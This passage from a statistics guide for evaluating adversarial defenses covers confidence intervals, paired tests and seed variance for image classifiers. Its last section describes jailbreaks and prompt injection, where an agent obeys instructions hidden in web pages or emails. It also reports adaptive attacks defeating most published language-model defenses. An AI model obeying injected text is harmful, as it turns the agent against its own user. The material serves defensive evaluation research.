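The exact interval's coverage is never below 95%, but it is often well above, so the interval is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless coverage of at least 95% is required. The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95%. Under the textbook conditions above, its lowest coverage is 93.6% with five expected successes and 93.8% with ten, again for very large n.

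Wilson's method also has a weakness when successes are extremely rare. If the true rate p is just below 0.18/n, a single success puts the lower end of the interval above p, and coverage falls to about 84%. With 1,000 inputs, this is a true rate of about 0.018%.

The Wilson interval is a reasonable default at any sample size. The exact interval is better if successes are extremely rare or if a decision depends on coverage of at least 95%. The normal approximation is adequate for a quick calculation with 1,000 or more inputs and a rate well away from 0% and 100%, as the last row of the table shows. The Python library SciPy computes both the Wilson and the exact interval from the number of successes and n, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation in a published table.

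The statistical literature mostly supports this rule. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval, the Jeffreys interval. For larger samples they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the normal formula.

However, they chose it because it is simple to teach, and they found all three very similar at those sizes. Their follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), shows that the Agresti–Coull interval is the longest of the five they compared. The Wilson interval is therefore at least as good for someone with software.

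Recent papers use Wilson's method for small test sets. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) replots its main accuracy results using only the lower Wilson limits. These limits averaged about eight percentage points below the observed accuracies in one set of results and about nine in another, so sampling error was substantial.

### What the interval covers

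All of these intervals are for p, the error rate under this particular panel of attacks. Because attacks can miss vulnerable inputs, the true robust error R is at least p. The lower end of each interval is therefore also a lower limit for R, but the upper end is not an upper limit for R.

In the example with 370 errors in 1,000 images, the interval is 34.0% to 40.0%, which is below the true robust error, R, of 41.5%. If the panel misses errors on 3% of inputs in the whole population, as it did in the sample, p is 38.5%, which the interval contains.

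When a paper reports robust accuracy instead of robust error, the two ends of the interval swap roles. In the example, the interval for accuracy under attack is 60.0% to 66.0%. True robust accuracy is unlikely to exceed 66.0%, but it could be far below 60.0%.

An evaluator who needs only the lower limit, which also holds for R, can make it one-sided by replacing 1.96 with 1.645. This gives 95% confidence that the robust error is at least 34.5%. An upper limit on error needs more careful wording because it holds only for the attack tested. *ARMOR++* reports a limit of this kind, a one-sided lower limit on what it calls adversarial reliability, defined as one minus the attack success rate. The limit allows for the finite sample, but a stronger attack could push reliability below it.

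The gap between p and R can be large. The robust accuracy of Zhang and Xu's (2020) CIFAR-10 defense fell from 68.7% to 36.45% under AutoAttack. If the original figure came from all 10,000 test images, its confidence interval had a half-width of 0.9 percentage points.

| Evaluation of Zhang and Xu's defense | Robust accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.7% | 67.8% to 69.6% |
| AutoAttack | 36.45% | 35.5% to 37.4% |

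The 32-point drop is about 35 times the half-width of the first interval. That interval may have been a good estimate of accuracy under the original attacks. Testing more images would have narrowed it without bringing it closer to 36.45%.

### How a proof supplies the missing side

A verifier can give an upper bound on robust error, which attacks can't. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests had been trained to make its robustness provable. At ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, its robust accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its proven robust accuracy was 93.32%.

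Attacks succeeded on 604 of 10,000 test images, and at most 668 could be vulnerable. The robust error on these images is therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%, with 64 images undecided. This range involves no statistical inference because it describes only the tested images.

To extend the range to new handwritten digits from the same source, the evaluator widens it at both ends to account for sampling error. The Wilson interval for 604 in 10,000 starts at 5.6%, and the one for 668 in 10,000 ends at 7.2%. Each end has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the robust error is between 5.6% and 7.2% with about 95% confidence, which corresponds to an accuracy of 92.8% to 94.4%.

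Here sampling error widens the range from 0.6 to 1.6 points, so it adds more than the undecided images do. Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the robust error of another network to between 14.36% and 30.81%, and sampling error would add less than a point at each end. A better verifier or a stronger attack would help much more there than additional images. Without a proof that some images are robust, the only certain upper limit on robust error is 100%.

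### Randomness in the attack

Many attacks start from random points or search at random, so repeating one on the same images can give a slightly different error rate. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on each of four models with four seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The table compares the standard deviation of each model's four results with the standard error from testing a finite number of images, which was 5,000 for ImageNet and 10,000 for the others.

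| Dataset and distance | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Standard error over images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 0.48 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 0.41 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 0.45 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 0.61 points |

The seeds hardly matter for these models. The software version can matter more, since different versions of the PyTorch libraries changed clean accuracy on the 5,000 ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points. But all four runs used the same images, so their agreement is no evidence that those images are typical. Reporting 62.82% ± 0.016 as a confidence interval would greatly understate the uncertainty, because the 95% half-width over images is 0.95 points.

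A small spread over seeds does not show that the attack is strong, either, because an attack that follows masked gradients can fail in the same way every time. Runs with similar error rates may also break different images. Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of 10,000 images. The error rate will be close to 10% every time, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but 30 runs together will break about 96% of the images.

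A similar but less dramatic drop occurred with the network by Xiao and colleagues (2020). Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. If an attacker could try several seeds, the evaluator should therefore bundle the runs. Averaging them gives the error rate for an attacker who makes one attempt.

In either case, n remains the number of images. Four runs on 1,000 images are not 4,000 independent trials, because an image that is easy to break in one run is usually easy to break in the next. *ARMOR++* runs each method with three seeds, takes the majority result for each image, and correctly computes a Wilson interval from 713 outcomes instead of 2,139. Pooling all the runs would have shrunk the half-width at p = 0.5 from 3.7 to 2.1 points without adding any images. The paper reports the variation between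 seeds separately. However, a majority vote counts an image as unbroken if only one seed succeeds, so it can understate what an attacker with three tries could do.

Readers also need to know what the seeds controlled. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a mean and standard deviation of 27.55% ± 0.37 over three seeds for an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy varied by a similar amount, and changing the attack's seed can't affect clean accuracy, so the seeds presumably affected training. Variation from training matters when comparing training methods, which the next section covers.

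### Randomness in the defense

Croce and colleagues exclude randomized defenses from RobustBench, partly because robust accuracy is defined differently for these defenses. If an attacker submits each altered image once, the error rate is the average of pᵢ over the images, where pᵢ is the probability that altered image i fools the model.

One run per image gives a column of zeros and ones, so the usual interval applies. It already allows for the defense's randomness as well as the choice of images. Running the defense k times on each image and averaging the results for that image makes the estimate more precise. The variance of the measured error rate is then

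(1/n) × [ (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / k + variance of pᵢ between images ]

More runs shrink only the first term in the brackets. The second term exists because some images are easier to break than others, and only more images can reduce its effect. In practice, the interval is M ± 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n per-image average results. The Wilson and exact formulas don't apply directly, because the averages are no longer all 0 or 1.

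The spread between whole runs measures only the first term. As an extreme case, suppose half the images always fool the defense and the other half never do. Every run on the same 1,000 images gives the same error rate, so the spread between runs is zero. But the rate would still vary between samples of 1,000 images, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

A more realistic calculation uses Croce and Hein's results for a defense by Yang and colleagues (2019). On 1,000 images, the defense's robust accuracy averaged 26.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points between runs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.39 points for a single run. Subtracting the variance between runs (1.39² − 0.85²) and taking the square root leaves a standard error of about 1.10 points due to the choice of images.

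| Calculation for the defense by Yang and colleagues | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| One run on 1,000 images | 1.39 points | 2.7 points |
| Average of five runs | 1.17 points | 2.3 points |
| Average of unlimited runs | 1.10 points | 2.2 points |
| Spread between five runs only | 0.38 points | 0.7 points |

The last row divides 0.85 by √5 and leaves out the variation from the choice of images, so its interval is less than a third as wide as it should be. These figures are approximate, since five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. But they show that a sixth run would add little, so an evaluator with more computing time should attack more images instead.

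One randomized defense, called randomized smoothing, needs an interval for every single image. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. If the probability of the most common answer is high enough, a theorem guarantees that no change up to a certain size can alter the defense's answer. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a common form of the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is

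radius = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

where q is a lower limit on that probability and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Nobody can compute the probability exactly, so researchers estimate it from noisy copies, usually 100,000 per image. They take q from a one-sided exact interval with a 0.1% chance of error. The exact method makes sense here because overstating q could certify an image that is not robust.

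The guarantee is weak when there are too few copies. Even if every copy gets the same answer, q can't exceed 0.001^(1/m) for m copies. With 100 copies, this limit is 93.3%, so the radius can't exceed 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius can reach about 3.8σ. Voráček shows that the exact interval is wider than necessary and proposes a randomized version whose coverage is exactly the chosen level.

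The share of images certified still needs a confidence interval over images, in addition to the intervals within each image. If smoothing certifies 600 of 1,000 test images at some radius, the certified share is 60%, with a Wilson interval of 56.9% to 63.0%. Each image that is not robust also has up to a 0.1% chance of being certified by mistake, which adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the share on average.

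## Deciding whether two defenses are tied

Most results tables compare several defenses, but a confidence interval describes only one. Two of the papers discussed earlier mark ties in their tables. Kurakin and colleagues compared ten versions of an Inception v3 classifier, nine of them trained on some kind of altered image. They tested each version on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and computed 95% intervals from the standard error. They bolded every method statistically tied for best in its column. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues did the same with 10,000 attacked images, treating two network designs separately.

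Marking ties is good practice because it stops readers from treating the difference between 76.5% and 76.2% as a ranking. But neither paper states how it used its intervals to decide which defenses were tied, and the obvious rules give different answers.

### Three rules for calling a tie

Suppose two defenses' error rates come from different random samples of inputs, and each has standard error s. The difference between them then has variance 2s² and standard error √2 s, or about 1.41s. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 s, or about 2.77s.

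Many people instead check whether the two intervals overlap. Each interval extends 1.96s from its center, so they stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. This test declares ties too readily because it allows for both samples being off by 1.96 standard errors in opposite directions at once, which is very rare. A third rule is to call the defenses tied if the second one's rate lies inside the first one's interval, but this ignores the second rate's sampling error.

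| Rule | Gap needed to call a difference | How often it separates two equal defenses |
|---|---|---|
| One interval excludes the other rate | 1.96s | 17% |
| Test of the difference | 2.77s | 5% |
| The intervals do not overlap | 3.92s | 0.6% |

If two 95% intervals don't overlap, a test of the difference will always find one. If they do overlap, the test may or may not find a difference. Readers who want a chart on which overlap means the test finds no difference can draw intervals of 1.39 standard errors on each side, which are roughly 83% intervals.

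The choice of rule changes how many methods tie for best in the clean-accuracy column of Kurakin and colleagues' comparison. The highest accuracy is 76.8%, with a standard error of 0.19 points. Under the third rule, four of the ten methods tie, because the lower end of the interval around 76.8% is just above 76.4%. Eight tie under each of the other two rules.

### Testing the difference

The test divides the gap between the measured error rates by its standard error:

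z = (M₁ − M₂) / √( M₁(1 − M₁)/n₁ + M₂(1 − M₂)/n₂ )

If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Otherwise the defenses are tied.

Two models trained by Tramèr and colleagues show how the same 0.6-point gap can lead to opposite answers. Both are Inception v3 classifiers trained partly on attacks computed on other models, two for the first classifier and three for the second. The researchers attacked each classifier with 20 transfer attacks and reported the highest error rate that any one of them caused, which was 34.0% for the first and 33.4% for the second. They measured clean error on the full test set, presumably all 50,000 validation images, and found 23.6% for the first and 24.2% for the second.

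The next table also compares the error of an ordinary adversarially trained model with that of the model trained with three others, under a random-step attack transferred from Inception v4. This comparison comes from an earlier version of the paper.

| Comparison | Images | Error rates | 95% intervals | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst transfer attack | 10,000 | 34.0% and 33.4% | 33.1% to 34.9%, 32.5% to 34.3% | 0.9 |
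| No attack | 50,000 | 23.6% and 24.2% | 23.2% to 24.0%, 23.8% to 24.6% | 2.2 |
| Random-step transfer attack | 10,000 | 30.8% and 29.1% | 29.9% to 31.7%, 28.2% to 30.0% | 2.6 |

The first two gaps are both 0.6 percentage points. The gap under attack is well within sampling error. The gap without an attack is measured on five times as many images and is significant, even though the intervals overlap. In the last row, the intervals barely overlap. Under the overlap rule this would count as a tie, but two models with equal true error rates would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

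Rounding makes the second result less certain. A published 23.6% could be anything from 23.55% to 23.65%, so the unrounded gap could be from 0.5 to 0.7 points, and z from 1.9 to 2.6. Reporting counts, or rates with two decimals, avoids this problem.

### Comparing defenses on the same inputs

The test above assumes that each defense was tested on its own random sample. Evaluators usually attack every defense on the same images, and an image that is easy to attack under one defense is often easy to attack under another. If the sample contains many such images, both error rates go up, but the gap between them barely changes. A paired comparison makes use of this by comparing the defenses' results on each image.

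Suppose two defenses, A and B, face the same panel on the same 1,000 images, with these results:

| | B survives | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survives | 490 | 50 | 540 |
| A fails | 30 | 430 | 460 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy is 54% for defense A and 52% for defense B. In an unpaired test, the difference has a standard error of 2.23 points and a z of 0.9, so the two defenses are tied by this test.

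On 920 of the images, however, the two defenses had the same outcome, and those images say nothing about which is better. The whole difference comes from the 50 images on which only A survived and the 30 on which only B did. Call these counts b and c. The standard error of the difference is then

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which is 0.89 points here. The paired z is 2.0/0.89, or 2.2, so the difference is significant. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, compared with −2.4 to 6.4 points for the unpaired test.

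McNemar's test does nearly the same calculation more simply. If the defenses were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, so b and c should be about equal. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 80 = 5.0

A value above 3.84, the square of 1.96, is significant at the 5% level.

An exact coin-flip probability is better when the defenses disagree on only a few images. If A alone survived on five images and B alone on none, McNemar's statistic would again be 5.0. But five coin flips all land the same way one time in 16, or 6.25%, so the result isn't significant. For 50 against 30, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven is about 3%.

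For a randomized defense with several runs per image, the evaluator can subtract B's average result from A's on each image. The interval for the lead is the mean of these differences plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √n.

A paired comparison has to match the two defenses' results by original image. The evaluator runs the attacks separately against each defense, because images computed against defense A are only a transfer attack on defense B. Both defenses must also be scored on the same set of original images. If each paper drops the images that its own model misclassified before the attack, the sets differ and some images have a result for only one defense.

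### Why to publish the result for each input

A paired test requires more than the two accuracies. If defenses A and B score 54% and 52% on the same 1,000 images, A survives on 20 more images than B (b − c = 20), but the number of images on which only one of them survives (b + c) could be anywhere from 20 to 940. If A survived on every image that B did and on 20 more, McNemar's statistic is 20, which is very strong evidence of a difference. If they both survived on only 60 images, the statistic is 0.43, which is hardly any evidence.

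The missing counts could change both conclusions about the Inception models. Under attack, the gap of 0.6 points is about 60 images in 10,000. If both models were tested on the same images and disagreed on no more than 937 of them, the difference would be significant under McNemar's test. Without an attack, the gap is about 300 images in 50,000, and both models were certainly tested on the same images. If they disagreed on a tenth of those images, z would be about 4.2. Even with the smallest gap that rounding allows, 250 images, z would be 3.5.

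A file that identifies each image, with one row per image and one column per attack, lets later researchers run the paired test against a new defense. They can also add a stronger attack to the panel without repeating the old ones. The file is small, so there is little reason not to publish it.

### Why a tie is not evidence of equality

Two defenses can tie because they are equally robust or because the test used too few inputs to tell them apart. In the early version of the 2017 paper, Tramèr and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's attack caused slightly more errors on handwritten digits than iterative FGSM (7.0% against 6.2% on one model), but that the difference was not statistically significant. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is slower, on only 1,000 digits, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 2.5 points. At the upper end of that interval,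 Carlini and Wagner's attack could be causing about 40% more errors than iterative FGSM.

Power is the probability that a test will find a difference of a given size if it exists. For an unpaired test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of inputs needed for each defense is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 0.84 is the value for 80% power. Near an error rate of 50%, detecting a gap of one point takes about 39,000 inputs per defense, almost four times the whole CIFAR-10 test set. With 1,000 inputs, the test would find that gap only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it finds a difference between equal defenses.

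| Inputs per defense | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

These figures are for unpaired tests near 50%. Pairing reduces the number of inputs considerably if the defenses mostly fail on the same ones. Let d be the share of inputs on which they disagree. The number of shared inputs needed is then roughly

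n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If d is 8%, as in the example with A and B, detecting a one-point gap takes about 6,300 inputs instead of 39,000. An evaluator can estimate d from a few hundred inputs before deciding how many to attack.

To claim that two defenses are equally good, an evaluator needs a different test. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the purpose at hand. A margin of two percentage points may be fine for choosing between two research ideas but too wide for a filter whose operators expect a 3% error rate. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, the defenses are equivalent at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level.

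Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence are separate, so all four combinations of results can occur. The next table shows the results for the comparisons above with a margin of two points.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception models, worst transfer attack | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.9 | −0.5 to 1.7 | No | Yes |
| Inception models, no attack | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
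| A and B, paired | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes | No |
| A and B, unpaired | 2.0 | −2.4 to 6.4 | −1.7 to 5.7 | No | No |

Readers most often misinterpret ties like the one in the last row. With a margin of one point, the first two rows would not be equivalent either, so evaluators need to choose the margin before seeing the results. Showing equivalence also takes a lot of data. If two defenses have the same true error rate, near 50%, an unpaired test needs about 10,700 inputs per defense to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within two points.

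### Many comparisons in one table

A table with ten defenses contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally robust and each was tested on its own sample, a test at the 5% level comparing the best and worst results would still find a significant difference about 63% of the time.

The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. How many comparisons to count depends on the claim. To bold every defense that could be the best in a table of ten, nine are enough, because the best defense can lose its bold only if one of the other nine beats it significantly by chance. Each comparison then needs a p-value below 5%/9, or 0.56%, which means a z above 2.77. Claims about every pair require counting all 45 comparisons, which raises the z threshold to 3.26.

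By coincidence, 2.77 is also the z at which two intervals of equal width stop overlapping. The overlap rule therefore works almost exactly like a Bonferroni correction for a column of ten unpaired results, such as those of Kurakin and colleagues. But it produces too many ties when there are only two or three rows, and far too many when the defenses are tested on the same inputs.

The correction can change a borderline result. Tramèr and colleagues list four Inception v3 models, so there are six pairs to compare, which raises the threshold for z to 2.64. The difference in clean error, with an unpaired z of 2.2, would no longer be significant, although it probably still would be in the paired test.

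Each additional column in the table adds more comparisons. An evaluator can avoid most of the resulting corrections by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new defense against the best earlier one under the bundled error. That comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the rest of the table can be treated as descriptive.

When several columns of a table favor the same defense, they don't necessarily confirm the result independently. In the table by Kurakin and colleagues, training on steps toward a random class gives slightly higher accuracy than training on steps toward the least likely class in all five columns. The leads are 0.1 to 0.3 points, and none is close to significant. All five columns use the same two models and the same photographs, so whatever favored one model in the first column probably favored it in the others too.

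### When the test picks the wrong winner

All of these tests assume that the measured error rates reflect robustness, so they can't detect an artifact such as label leaking. In the comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, label leaking put the model trained on FGSM first in all four columns with an attack. Its lead over the next method ranges from 6.3 to 10.7 points, with z at least 23, so it would win under any of the three rules and after any correction.

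| Training method | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Step toward a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Step toward the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| No adversarial training | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |

Without the FGSM row, the two target-class methods tie for best in every attacked column, and these are the two that the paper recommends.

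The same comparison uses different attacks for different rows. Kurakin and colleagues tested eight of the methods with FGSM but two with the least-likely-class attack, presumably because those two train on images close to what FGSM produces. One of the two scored 22.5% at ε = 16, well below the 36.7% of the model without adversarial training. Part of that gap may be due to the attack, since an undefended model in the paper's main results kept only 29.5% accuracy under the least-likely-class attack at the same ε. A test of the difference between two defenses is meaningful only if both were tested with the same set of attacks.

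Even an identical panel can be weaker against one defense than against another. With p again the share of all inputs that the panel would break, let m be the share that are vulnerable but that it would miss, so that R = p + m. Then

R_A − R_B = (p_A − p_B) + (m_A − m_B)

The statistical test accounts for sampling error but not for adversarial examples that the attacks fail to find. Suppose the panel of attacks breaks 46% of inputs on defense A and 48% on defense B, but misses adversarial examples for another 6% of inputs on A, which masks its gradients, and another 1% on B. The true robust errors are then 52% and 49%, so B is better. Running the same attacks on more inputs would only make the test more likely to favor A.

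The effect of this on the 2017 comparison is partly known. For the larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the worst transfer attack caused 34.5% errors after ordinary adversarial training and 27.0% after training with other models' attacks, a gap of more than 11 standard errors. In a later note, Tramèr and colleagues report that newer transfer attacks raise the error of every model in the table to at least 78%. They say their training method still helps against these attacks, so its advantage seems to be real. But the original error rates, including the tied 34.0% and 33.4%, were far too low and are only weak lower bounds on the true error.

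### Comparing trained models and comparing training methods

Comparing the robustness of two finished models, as above, is enough for someone choosing which one to deploy. But papers usually propose a training method, and the same method produces a somewhat different model with each random seed, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the images. A test on one model from each method can show that those two models differ, but it can't separate the effect of the method from the difference between seeds.

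Tramèr and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show that comparing a single pair of models can be misleading. They trained networks of four designs with ordinary adversarial training, then with attacks from one other model added, and then with attacks from three. The table gives the highest error rate under 12 transfer attacks.

| Network design | Ordinary adversarial training | One other model | Three other models |
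|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

Adding one other model reduces the error by 12.1 points for design C and raises it by 6.1 points for design D. If the researchers used all 10,000 test digits, both changes are at least nine standard errors, so someone who tested only one design could have concluded with high statistical confidence that adding a model helps or that it hurts, depending on the design. The table has only one model for each combination, so it doesn't show whether the network design or the individual training run caused the difference.

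Kurakin and colleagues report three sets of results for what appears to be the same training setup, an Inception v3 trained with half of each batch altered by a single step toward the least likely class. All the results are accuracies under that one-step attack.

| Part of the paper | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
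| Comparison of activation functions | 77.5% | 74.6% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Comparison of batch mixtures | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% |

Clean accuracy hardly differs between these supposedly identical models, but accuracy under attack differs by up to 1.6 points, or more than five standard errors. Some of this may come from settings the paper doesn't list for each experiment. Kurakin and colleagues found, for instance, that turning off dropout and label smoothing, two common training aids, raises accuracy under attack by 1 to 1.5 points. Whatever the cause, the two recommended methods differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, far less than the supposedly identical models do.

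### How much robustness varies between training runs

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measured variation between runs directly. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image, and counted how many it could prove robust.

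Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points over the ten networks, but the certified share at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. The largest gap between two seeds was 83 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, less than the 28.9-point standard deviation across seeds.

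The variation on MNIST can't be sampling error, since the standard error for 100 images is at most five points and every network was tested on the same images. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves and found that the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 96.6%.

It is less clear how this applies to the 11 papers. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make a network easy to certify, and results from methods designed for certification may vary less. An image also counts as a failure in the certified share whenever the verifier runs out of time. On the usual 0-to-1 scale, ε = 0.007 is less than two steps out of 255, and an attack would probably break very few digits at that limit. Much of the variation may therefore come from how easily the verifier can handle each network rather than from how many adversarial examples the network has.

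Results varied less in their second experiment, on photographs of the surface of Mars that may contain frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six limits and 11.8 at the other. With 100 images, sampling error alone could explain much of the smaller deviations, and the correlation between the two halves was as low as 31.1%.

Le and Cao report that the standard deviation on the Mars images is significantly greater than 8.5 points, the second-largest improvement in their survey. Recomputing the test from the standard deviation of 11.8 gives a p-value of about 4%. But 11.8 is the highest of six results, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.8%. The MNIST result is extreme enough to remain significant after any such correction.

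Measured accuracy under attack probably varies much less. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model from the previous section had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in robust accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds, close to the standard error of 0.45 points from 10,000 images. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.3 points. For comparison, Le and Cao cite a study by Picard that found a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5 points in ordinary ImageNet accuracy over 50 seeds.

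To compare two training methods, an evaluator trains r models with each, runs the same panel on all of them, and treats each model's error rate as a single observation. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√( (s₁² + s₂²) / r )

With so few observations, 1.96 is too small a multiplier. Student's t distribution gives 2.78 for three runs per method and 2.10 for ten.

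| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 points | 3 | 0.8 points |
| 28.9 points | 10 | 27 points |

If runs varied as much as Le and Cao's MNIST networks, detecting a ten-point improvement with 80% power would take about 130 runs per method. An improvement smaller than the standard deviation between runs may still be real, because the improvement should be compared with the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. One run per method is not enough to estimate that standard error.

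This calculation treats the test images as fixed. To also account for variation from the choice of images, the evaluator can use a bootstrap that resamples both runs and images, with the same images for every model in each resample.

When adversarial training takes too much compute to repeat many times, two or three runs of each method are still much better than one. Le and Cao object to training several models and reporting the most robust one, because that tunes the seed on the test set. Someone who only wants a good model to deploy can reasonably choose among seeds if they use one set of images to choose and another to measure the chosen model's robustness. The advantage of a good seed would mostly have carried over to the second set for the MNIST networks, but much of it could have disappeared for the Mars images.

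## Testing language-model defenses

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them instead of its user's request. Developers defend against both with extra training, added instructions and filters. Evaluators test these defenses much as they test image classifiers, by running attacks and counting how many succeed.

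Several parts of the test change when the model writes text. An attacker can send any text, so there is no agreed equivalent of ε. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. There is no correct label to check an answer against, so a judge, which can be a person or a program, has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Test sets are also small, often tens or hundreds of prompts, compared with the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

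Without ε, evaluators must define the threat model some other way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, suggest specifying what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test prompts represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access. They also find the term "attack success rate" misleading, because papers often use it for the share of harmful requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded, perhaps after hundreds of tries, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded.

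### Fixed prompt sets

Many evaluators test a defense on a published list of attack prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defenses, using a large computing budget and methods adapted to each defense. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the papers introducing them had reported success rates near zero. Against two of the defenses, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human testers from a contest with over 500 participants succeeded in every scenario they were given, but the fixed attack succeeded in none.

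The 12 success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper. But they checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors don't explain the gaps between their results and the original ones.

The prompts on a published list worked against some earlier model, and a developer may since have trained on them or written filters for them, so a low success rate shows only that the defense stops those prompts. If 10 of 1,000 listed prompts succeed, the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.8%, but that interval doesn't estimate how often an attacker would succeed with new prompts.

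Fixed lists of attacks also stop being informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and Anthropic retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A fixed list is still an easy way to catch a bad defense, since a high attack success rate is enough to reject it.

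Attacks on language models also have many settings, and papers often report results for only one or a few configurations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the gap between the best configuration's success rate and the average, and the share of prompts that at least one configuration breaks. The second figure is the bundled error from the section on combining attacks.

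### A comparison with 20 prompts per defense

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared five families of attack on seven small open-weight models. They used 50 prompts per family, or 250 per model, and sampled one response to each. They tested four defenses on only two of the models, with 20 prompts each.

One of the defenses has the model paraphrase each prompt before answering it. With this defense, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The table gives the counts with 95% Wilson intervals. The intervals for the change use Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals and treats the two runs as unpaired.

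| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 9 of 20 (26% to 66%) | 10 of 20 (30% to 70%) |
| Paraphrase defense | 1 of 20 (1% to 24%) | 12 of 20 (39% to 78%) |
| Change in points | −40 (−61 to −13) | +10 (−19 to +37) |

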